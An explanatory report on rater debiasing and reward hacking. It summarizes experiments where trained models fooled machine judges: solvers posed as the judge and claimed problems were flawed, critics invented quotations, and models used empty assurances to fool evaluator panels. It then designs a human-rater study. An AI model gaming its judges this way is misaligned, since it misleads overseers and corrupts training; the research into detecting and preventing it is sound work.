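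Requiring judges to cite physical evidence would also change what debaters say. The colonel's pockets are as physical as the dents in the carpet. A debater who knew that judges needed an object to cite would talk about the pockets, giving a judge who had not read the story a reason to write down for accusing the wrong person.

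## Machine judges tested while the model was being trained

In the experiments with human judges of debates, no debater learned from the verdicts. Studying how a model adapts to its raters takes far more verdicts than people can easily supply, so researchers mostly use machine judges, which are language models prompted to grade answers. Training a model on their verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

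Using people instead of machine judges during training would take far more time and money. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained small models against machine judges in 36 main runs, each producing 76,800 answers to grade. At three minutes a verdict, the limit in Wen and colleagues' reading task, people would have needed about 138,000 hours to grade them all. Even at $1.50 a verdict, which those raters earned when they were wrong, the grading would have cost more than $4 million. The whole project took about 242 hours on single graphics processors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words or word fragments, which nobody could read fast enough to guide training. They expect people to design the rules and audit the results instead.

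Machine judges share only some of people's biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026) summarizes research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both. But *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) cites a study in which language models marked down expressions of uncertainty and people did not, so a model trained against a machine judge may learn to stop expressing uncertainty sooner than one trained on human ratings. Experiments with machine judges are therefore better evidence about how well aids to judgment work when answers are optimized to fool the judge than about which cues would fool a person.

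### A critic that trains alongside the model

The most direct test so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on competition mathematics problems and had a weaker model judge its solutions. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself and did not change during training. The model being trained started slightly below that rate and soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, to simulate developers whose raters know less than the model.

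In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge graded it eight times. The reward r was the share of those verdicts that accepted the solution. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, writing a short critique of the solution before the judge decided. The solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r. After training, a developer would use only the solver.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is a rescaled version of discernment, H − F. If p is again the share of answers that are correct, and a is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, then

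coefficient = (H − F) × √( p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a)) )

They treated a drop in this number during training as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge and trained critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
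| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The judge's coefficient declined steadily in the baseline and held up for much longer with the critic. The critic also closed 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and the peak with known answers, though that is only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues think the lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without known answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

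The statistics overstate how certain the two-point gain is. The comparison uses three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which the researchers admit makes it overconfident. The difference between a collapse and a plateau is much larger and does not depend on that calculation.

In the baseline, which had no critic, the solver learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's words or a critic's. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes said the problem was flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

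The judge was the same model with the same instructions throughout, so the change in the solutions must have made it check less. When it was given a critic's objection, it kept working through the solution step by step. The worked example's assumption that raters would follow a protocol just as carefully after the trained model adapted may be too optimistic if an optimized answer can make careful checking seem unnecessary.

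### The critic's own tricks

Although the critic was usually instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, it did not learn to be fair. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A version instructed to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way, because both earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

Some of the critic's objections were useful, such as pointing out a step that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, or demands for a rejection in bold type and capital letters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a one-sided critic, much as a court accepts a one-sided lawyer, provided that the solver's answers improve. But they found much of the persuasion silly and consider it a serious limitation.

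The good results also depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, and accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. Kenton and colleagues now think that training a critic without such restrictions will by default teach it to exploit the judge. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

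The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. Against this judge, the critic mostly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached without a reply. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. The weakened judge more closely resembles a hurried rater, so it matters that the extra round of argument helped it, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

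Two simpler aids failed. In the first, the judge picked the better of two solutions to the same problem, in the hope that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than it did the baseline judge, apparently because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. This test was preliminary, but comparing pairs of answers is the usual setup in RLHF. In the second, the model had to break its solution into short numbered steps, which were meant to be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster.

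Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by another team, which also trained solvers and critics on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Those critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge got worse during training, but the solvers still became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were initially too easy for the other team's model, which led that team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. Even so, the experiment shows that a judge can get worse while the model it trains improves. A critic that attacks every solution makes the judge accept fewer correct answers, but correct answers may still be easier to defend than wrong ones, and that difference is enough for training.

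### Does the critic need training too?

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection instead. For each of 28 difficult questions on programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model then judged the exchanges for about $3 per question, which is what Wen and colleagues paid one person for one correct verdict.

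A single pool of answers is enough to calculate the effect of any strength of selection. If a pool holds N answers ranked by the judge's score, the chance that best-of-n selection picks the answer in position k, counting up from the worst, is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers, selecting the best of 10 draws picks the top answer 18% of the time, and selecting the best of 20 picks it 33% of the time. The same formula with the ranking reversed describes a critic that picks its most damaging critique, so the researchers could strengthen the solver and the critic separately.

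Selecting solutions against the judge alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points but lowered it on the programming questions, even though the judge accepted more of the solutions there. Adding a critic prevented that drop. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques, instead of using the critic's first one, barely changed accuracy.

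The last result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, in which an untrained critic did no better than no critic. The methods may explain the difference. Selection can only choose among answers the model would already write to one question, while training can teach the model a trick that works on every question. Kenton and colleagues found signs of such tricks when they trained on a fifth of their problems. The model's skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. An untrained critic may therefore be enough against selection but not against training. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method misses such tricks, and with 28 questions it could not rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

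One of its examples also shows that a critique can lead the judge to the right verdict with false arithmetic. A wrong program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting from the middle, the formula gives 6, but the right answer is 5. A weak critique gave the answer as 6 and accepted that the formula matched, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique gave the answer as 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. A critic could use false arithmetic against a correct program too.

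### Debiasing measured on fixed questions

Most research on debiasing machine judges does not train the answering model. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three judges on seven biases, with 500 fixed items for each. They tried two aids that closely resemble the protocols for human raters. One was a warning that described the bias, given before the judge saw the answers. The other, which they call self-debiasing, had the judge review its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again.

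Self-debiasing improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. The warning also usually helped, and on one bias it helped more than self-debiasing. When wrong answers cited fabricated studies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time with neither, 84.4% with self-debiasing and 90.6% with the warning.

The transcripts suggest why. The model's review of its verdict often identified a citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still concluded that the model had chosen the answer for its relevance rather than its air of authority. The review corrected 28 of 106 mistakes, and the warning corrected 62. Similarly, Tetlock's participants judged the murder trial more evenly only if they knew before reading that they would have to justify themselves. But when the wrong answers were longer than the correct ones, the review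 did better than the warning with all three judges.

Yin and colleagues did not train a model against any of the debiased judges, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement would survive such training. Three of their seven tests, on fabricated authority, confident tone and polished formatting, give particular reason for doubt. In these tests, they added the cue to every wrong answer and rewrote every correct answer to sound plain, casual or hesitant. A judge that always picked the plainer answer would have scored 100% without knowing any facts. The warnings told judges to ignore the cue and not to prefer answers without it, but we can't tell from the scores whether they did.

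After re-optimization, a model's wrong answers might be plain and hesitant, and its correct answers might cite real studies. Yin and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when they tested a rival aid, a small model trained to detect four of the seven biases. On the three biases it had not seen in training, its advice made the judges worse in five of nine cases. Nobody had changed the answers to defeat it, but they contained different cues from the ones it had been trained to detect.

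Other work on debiasing judges uses similar materials. For example, *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares debiasing strategies on a controlled set of 375 answer pairs.

### When the more accurate judge was easier to exploit

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers can still fail when a model is trained against it. Lyu and colleagues compared an existing judge specialized for grading mathematics with the general model it came from. They averaged each judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong answers. On ordinary answers, the specialist scored 97.9% and the general model 93.3%. But when the researchers trained the same model against each judge on hard problems, it learned to exploit the specialist in all three runs and the general model in only one.

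The specialist accepted two kinds of answer that contained no mathematics on more than 60% of problems, while the general model accepted them on 13% and 37%. Models hardly ever write such answers unprompted, so this weakness barely affected the specialist's accuracy score, which was based on ordinary answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports the same pattern more generally, with model-based graders more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed tests but easier to exploit in training.

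An aid that looks excellent on fixed items can fail in training, but one that looks weak can also prove valuable. Before Kenton and colleagues' experiment, tests of debate without training had produced mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters could. In their experiment, the critic's main benefit was preventing a decline, which no test on fixed solutions could have measured.

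Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict which flaw in a judge a model would find first. They reasoned that training can reinforce a trick only if the model happens to use it and the judge happens to accept it. With 256 answers graded at each training step, they defined

exposure = 256 × (share of answers that use the trick) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

A trick that appears in 4% of answers and works 30% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that works 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers has an exposure of about 0.7. The model exploited at least one trick in 12 of the main runs, and the first trick it exploited always had the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. The model did not exploit any trick with an exposure below 1.92 in the main runs.

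This refines the four-cue example, in which the model adopted whichever cue had the highest acceptance rate. Early in training, a model is more likely to adopt a moderately effective cue it already uses often than a more effective one it uses less. In several of the runs, a cue with a higher acceptance rate later replaced the first one. A developer who looks only at the first cue the model adopts could therefore underestimate the final false-positive rate.

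Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule blocking one trick, and in each the model still ended up using another. In two of them, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, which didn't change the outcome because the model had been moving toward a different one. In the other two, they blocked the trick the model had originally settled on, and it switched to another only 10 or 20 steps later, in runs of 300 steps.

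These experiments used small models and unusual tricks. The tricks were so rare at first (19 in 174,760 answers) that the researchers had to add them to the model's earlier training before any could become common. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, because on easy ones the model earned plenty of reward from correct answers and a trick had little advantage. Human raters are probably also most likely to be fooled on questions the model seldom gets right.

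How long a model takes to find a judge's flaw varies a great deal. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus for a feature such as particular words or self-praise, then trained a model against it. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. A researcher who stopped at step 100 would have declared most of these biased judges safe. The model tended to find a bias sooner when the favoured feature had often appeared in good answers early in training. Quotations in an answer about a story might well be such a feature, since good answers often contain them.

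### Panels and known answers

Consulting several judges as a precaution failed in the one training experiment here that tried it. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on grade-school mathematics by asking an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and rewarding the model according to the probability that the evaluator would say yes. At first this worked about as well as training on the known answers, raising accuracy from about 30% to over 90%.

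When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had begun repeating its final answer and adding empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". They attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree familiar from surveys of people. They then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators based on different models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

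The researchers prevented the collapse by putting the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for a random share of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of questions and declined only slightly at 1%. Egashira and colleagues needed a much larger share of sound checks, one training step in two, to prevent a collapse with their flawed checkers.

One reason for the difference may be that Rentschler and Roberts used the logarithm of the evaluator's probability as the reward, which heavily penalizes wrong answers that the evaluator detects. Suppose the evaluator gives a sound solution an 80% chance of being correct and a convincing wrong one 99%, but gives the wrong one only 0.1% when it has the correct answer. The rewards are then −0.22, −0.01 and −6.9. With these invented figures, convincing wrong answers get a lower average reward than sound solutions once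 the evaluator has the correct answer to about 3% of questions. If the reward were the probability itself, that share would have to be about 19%.

A developer could apply this to human raters by giving them expert answers to a random sample of questions, as long as the model cannot tell which questions are in the sample. Rentschler and Roberts took the problems with known answers from the same set as the other problems. Experts will find some kinds of questions much easier to settle than others, and a model might learn to be accurate on the easier ones and persuasive on the rest, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to treat its most persuadable users differently.

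## How to test whether the benefit survives adaptation

Researchers can use machine judges to watch a model adapt, but testing how well human judgment holds up requires people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) was an early call for research with human judges. Language models were then too weak to argue convincingly, so the paper proposed experiments in which some people play the AI systems and others judge them. One aim was to learn whether debiasing, practice or formal training makes people better judges.

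They warned that an experimenter who picks debaters at random might conclude that honesty wins, when more experienced debaters would have learned to lie successfully. A debiasing study on fixed items can mislead in the same way. They also guessed that debate amplifies whatever judges bring to it, so it helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. They thought only experiments could show whether people are above that threshold.

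A direct test has to compare two developers, one whose model adapts to plain ratings and one whose model adapts to ratings collected under a debiasing protocol.

### The task and the raters

Irving and Askell wanted tasks where the experimenters know the answer, the wrong answers sound plausible, and the judge can check some of the facts. The reading task that Wen and colleagues used fits well. To test adaptation with it, researchers would keep the correct answers away from the raters and out of the training, and use them only for scoring. Unlike in the original study, they would give the whole story to the answering model and the reward model. They would train and test on different stories.

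They then randomly divide the raters into three groups. All raters see one answer at a time, have three minutes to accept or reject it, and earn the same bonus for a correct verdict.

- The plain group gets no further instructions.
- The justification group learns before opening the task that a reviewer will question them about some verdicts, but not what the reviewer thinks. They must write a reason, and copy a line from the story that the answer does not quote, before they can accept or reject it.
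- The consider-the-opposite group must name one thing that the story should contain if the answer were wrong, and look for it. One is enough, since asking for many alternatives can backfire.

All three groups need the same time limit, or a protocol might look good only because it gave people longer to read. The justification group gets two treatments at once, a reviewer and a writing task, and separating their effects would take a fourth group.

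### Three trained models and twelve cells

The researchers first have the starting model answer all the questions. The raters judge its answers about the training stories. The researchers train a reward model on each group's ratings, then train a copy of the starting model against each reward model. New raters, again randomly assigned to the three protocols, then judge answers about the test stories. The starting model's answers about those stories serve as the fixed items.

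Each cell in the table stands for a false-positive rate. The first letter is the protocol used by the raters who judge the answers (P for plain, J for justification, O for consider-the-opposite). The second character is the protocol used for the ratings that trained the model, or 0 for the fixed items.

| Fresh raters' protocol | Fixed items | Model trained on plain ratings | Model trained on justification ratings | Model trained on consider-the-opposite ratings |
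|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | P0 | PP | PJ | PO |
| Justification | J0 | JP | JJ | JO |
| Consider-the-opposite | O0 | OP | OJ | OO |

For the justification requirement, P0 − J0 is the ordinary benefit that laboratory studies measure. PP − JP is the benefit against answers optimized for plain raters, the benefit a developer would see in the first week after changing protocols. PP − JJ is the benefit after re-optimization, so the fraction of the ordinary benefit retained is (PP − JJ) / (P0 − J0). Replacing J with O gives the corresponding figures for consider-the-opposite.

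The other cells help explain the result. If PJ is low and JJ is high, the model has learned tricks that work mainly on people who have to give reasons. If both are low, its mistakes have become easier for everyone to see.

Liang and colleagues made a small table of this kind for their two shopping assistants. They asked customers how satisfied they were and also scored each purchase objectively. A product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. Customers averaged −0.16 with the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 with the one trained on ratings given after the outcome.

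However, their two rating procedures differed in what raters knew, not in how they reasoned. A language model supplied all the training ratings, and the human test covered only ten shopping scenarios. Kenton and colleagues measured the equivalents of PP and JJ for a machine judge, with a trained critic in place of a debiasing instruction.

### What to measure

The false-positive rate is not enough, because training may also change how often the model is right. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both of their models got wrong. With three trained models, fewer questions qualify, and they are the hardest ones. It would also help to report the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. If raters accept 60% of wrong answers, that share is 30% for a model that is right half the time and 18% for one that is right 70% of the time.

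To detect blanket scepticism, the researchers also need to measure discernment and the share of correct answers that raters accept. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust is less useful for comparing protocols because it depends on the model's accuracy. If raters accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, false trust is 33% when half the answers are correct and 11% when four in five are.

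Rater time matters even when every protocol has the same time limit, so the researchers record how long each judgment takes. A protocol that takes twice as long as plain rating has to beat two plain raters judging the same answer.

The last measure is an audit of the cues in each model's answers, with correct and wrong answers counted separately. The audit should cover length, quotations, the number of factual claims and expressions of doubt, and someone should check every quotation against the story. Models also find cues that nobody thought to list. Kenton and colleagues analysed their solver's solutions, partly with automated tools, and discovered that it was posing as the judge. Researchers could also train a simple classifier to guess which model wrote an answer, and see which features it relies on.

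### Results that would favour each expectation

The researchers should write down their predictions before training starts. The table gives invented false-positive rates for two predictions. One is that the protocols keep working, and the other is that they only change which cues fool raters.

| Cells | If the benefit survives | If only the cues change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed items (P0, J0) | 45%, 35% | 45%, 35% |
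| Answers optimized for plain raters (PP, JP) | 65%, 50% | 65%, 50% |
| Each protocol with its own model (PP, JJ) | 65%, 54% | 65%, 63% |
| Retained benefit | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The expectations differ only after answers are re-optimized for the debiased raters, so a study that tests only fixed items, or answers optimized for raters without debiasing, can't show which expectation is correct.

A retained benefit near or above 1 would favour the view that the protocols keep working, especially if the model trained on justification ratings also became more accurate. A JJ close to PP would favour the view that they stop working, especially if the audit showed that the model had replaced one cue with another. If discernment did not improve, a high retained benefit would mean only that the raters had become stricter.

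Repeating the experiment with stories of about 700 words, which a rater can finish in three minutes, would test how much the benefit depends on raters reaching the evidence. If the benefit persisted with short stories but disappeared with long ones, the developer would do best to give raters more reading time.

### How many judgments

Suppose a protocol lowers the false-positive rate from p₁ = 60% to p₂ = 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs about

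n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments of wrong answers. That comes to 384, and a slightly stricter version of the formula gives about 390. Wen and colleagues needed far fewer, because a rise from 41% to 65% takes only about 65 per cell.

The main question is whether the benefit of debiasing shrinks after re-optimization, for instance from 10 points on fixed items to zero. Testing this takes four cells instead of two, which doubles the variance, so each cell needs about 780 judgments. Detecting a drop from 10 points to 5 takes four times as many, roughly 3,100 per cell.

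Even with 780 per cell, the ratio is rough because each benefit has a margin of error of about 5 points. If the researchers measured a benefit of 10 points on fixed items and 5 after re-optimization, the ratio would be 0.5, but the true value could plausibly be anything from 0 to 1. They should report both benefits along with the ratio.

These figures assume that every judgment is independent. In practice each rater judges several answers, and some raters are more lenient than others. If each rater makes m judgments and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

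1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten judgments per rater and a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1.45. That raises 390 judgments to about 570, and 780 to about 1,130, which takes 113 raters per cell.

Assigning raters carefully can avoid most of this increase when estimating the gap between the two benefits. That gap, (P0 − J0) − (PP − JJ), equals (JJ − J0) − (PP − P0). If each rater judges both fixed items and a trained model's answers, each bracket in the second expression compares raters with themselves, so a rater's general leniency cancels out.

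Correlation between judgments of the same answer is a bigger problem, because some wrong answers fool almost everyone. If nine raters judge each answer and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, the study needs 2.6 times as many judgments as it would if the verdicts were independent. Adding questions is therefore better than adding raters per question, and the 250 questions that Wen and colleagues used for each task would be too few.

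The main comparisons need eight of the twelve cells (all except PJ, PO, JO and OJ). If each cell has 1,130 wrong answers and 1,130 correct ones, raters would make about 18,000 judgments. At three minutes each, this would take about 900 hours, six times as long as Wen and colleagues' human study. Collecting the training ratings at the same pace would take another 1,500 hours if each of three groups gave 10,000 ratings, the number of comparisons Liang and colleagues trained on per task.

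Extra raters cannot make up for too few training runs, because repeated runs can give different results, as they did for Lyu and colleagues. Three runs per protocol is a sensible minimum. When Chandna and colleagues trained with full stories, each run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, so comparing three protocols with three runs each would take nearly a month on the same hardware.

A team that doesn't have the resources to do all this should test one protocol properly. Liu and colleagues planned for only five judges per manipulated debate, too few to measure each of their four manipulations separately.

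### Cheaper versions

Best-of-N selection avoids the need to train an answering model. Each protocol's reward model instead picks the highest-scoring of perhaps 64 answers from the starting model. This worked on real people in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, but unlike training, it cannot teach a model new tactics, such as posing as the judge. Researchers would still have to collect ratings to train the reward models.

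Researchers could run the experiment without machine learning by paying people to write misleading answers, as Irving and Askell suggested. The researchers would tell the writers which protocol the raters follow, pay them for every wrong answer that a rater accepts, and show them the verdicts. After each round, they would keep the most successful writers. This would partly address the warning about unpractised debaters, and the writers could deliberately look for weaknesses in the protocol.

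People are weaker persuaders than models, though. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared people paid to steer quiz takers towards a given answer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Quiz takers went along with the human persuaders on 85.1% of questions where the persuader argued for the right answer and 35.4% where the persuader argued for the wrong one. For Claude the figures were 88.6% and 45.7%. The gap between the two rates, which is this report's measure of discernment, was about 50 points with human persuaders and 43 with Claude.

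Newer models are probably further ahead of paid writers, so a protocol that fails against the writers is unlikely to work against a trained model. Even a protocol that works against the writers may fail against the model.

Human liars also give themselves away in ways that a model would not. Irving and Askell built a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. They realized the judge could spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie quickly. Showing raters only finished answers removes some of these signs.

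The cheapest test uses simulated raters, which are language models told to follow each protocol. They can supply ratings for many rounds of training, but an instruction may affect a model differently from a person, or even from another model. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) shows how much the effect varies.

After ten machine judges were told to decide conservatively, their rate of rejecting wrong answers rose by 25% overall. It rose by 22.7 percentage points for one judge but fell by 1.0 point for another.

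Simulated raters seem especially unsuitable for studying accountability to a reviewer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, pressed thirteen language models to abandon a preference they had just stated, and the median model did so 91.4% of the time. Liang and colleagues compromised by using simulated raters for training and people for the test. Doing the same here would save the 1,500 hours of training ratings, but the answering model might adapt to weaknesses that people don't share.

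### Noisy ratings can make a protocol look robust

Raters often disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If each person has a fixed preference but reports it wrongly with probability ε, two reports agree with probability

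(1 − ε)² + ε²

This equals 0.68 when ε is 0.2, meaning one report in five is wrong. Random errors at that rate shrink any difference in acceptance rates to 60% of its size (1 − 2ε). A protocol that would lower false positives by 10 points among raters who made no such errors would lower them by only 6 points among these raters, and detecting the smaller effect takes nearly three times as many judgments. Ten people comparing answers by taste may be a poor guide to how raters behave on questions with a correct answer, where they are probably more consistent.

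Noisy ratings can produce a false success in training. If writing reasons under time pressure makes ratings erratic, the reward model learns little and the answering model barely adapts. JJ then stays low because the protocol has not been tested against optimized answers.

A reward model's accuracy and its own scores can fail to show the harm done by bad labels. When Wu randomly swapped 10% of the labels in a preference dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. With half the labels swapped, best-of-N selection did no better than picking answers at random, but the reward model's scores kept rising as N grew. Errors on close calls, where people are least certain, did the most damage.

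A better check is whether fresh raters accept more answers from the model trained on their protocol than from the starting model. If they don't, the model has not adapted, so the retained benefit is not evidence that the protocol survives adaptation. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items, rewording others and randomizing the order to find inconsistent raters. When they removed such raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Tiredness may matter too, and the more demanding protocols would presumably tire raters sooner. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that changes in a rater's state during a session could distort the labels and carry over into the trained model.

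The result can also depend on how long the model is trained. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one model's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460, while its rating from an independent judge fell from 803 to 502. Fresh raters should therefore judge copies of each model saved at several stages of training. Kenton and colleagues did something similar with their machine judge, pairing solvers and critics from different stages to see when each had stopped improving.

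### Raters who learn, and reasons that come too late

Raters may get better or worse during the test. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made students warier of a bad adviser, so researchers should tell raters how they did only after the last item. Raters' judgments may still drift, since Claude's influence on people weakened over a ten-question quiz while human persuaders' influence did not. Mixing the answers from all the models in random order stops this drift from favouring one model.

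That suits a clean comparison, but a developer's raters judge the same model for weeks. A smaller group could also judge one model for weeks and receive feedback on a sample of their verdicts, to test whether experience adds to a protocol's benefit or replaces it.

It also matters whether raters write their explanation before or after they choose. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many wrote reasons for an answer they had not picked. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

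Reasons written after a choice are weak evidence of what led to it, so the audit of cues should not depend on them. This is also why the justification group has to write before the accept and reject buttons work. A rater can still decide silently and then look for a reason, so the software should record which parts of the story each rater opened before starting to write.
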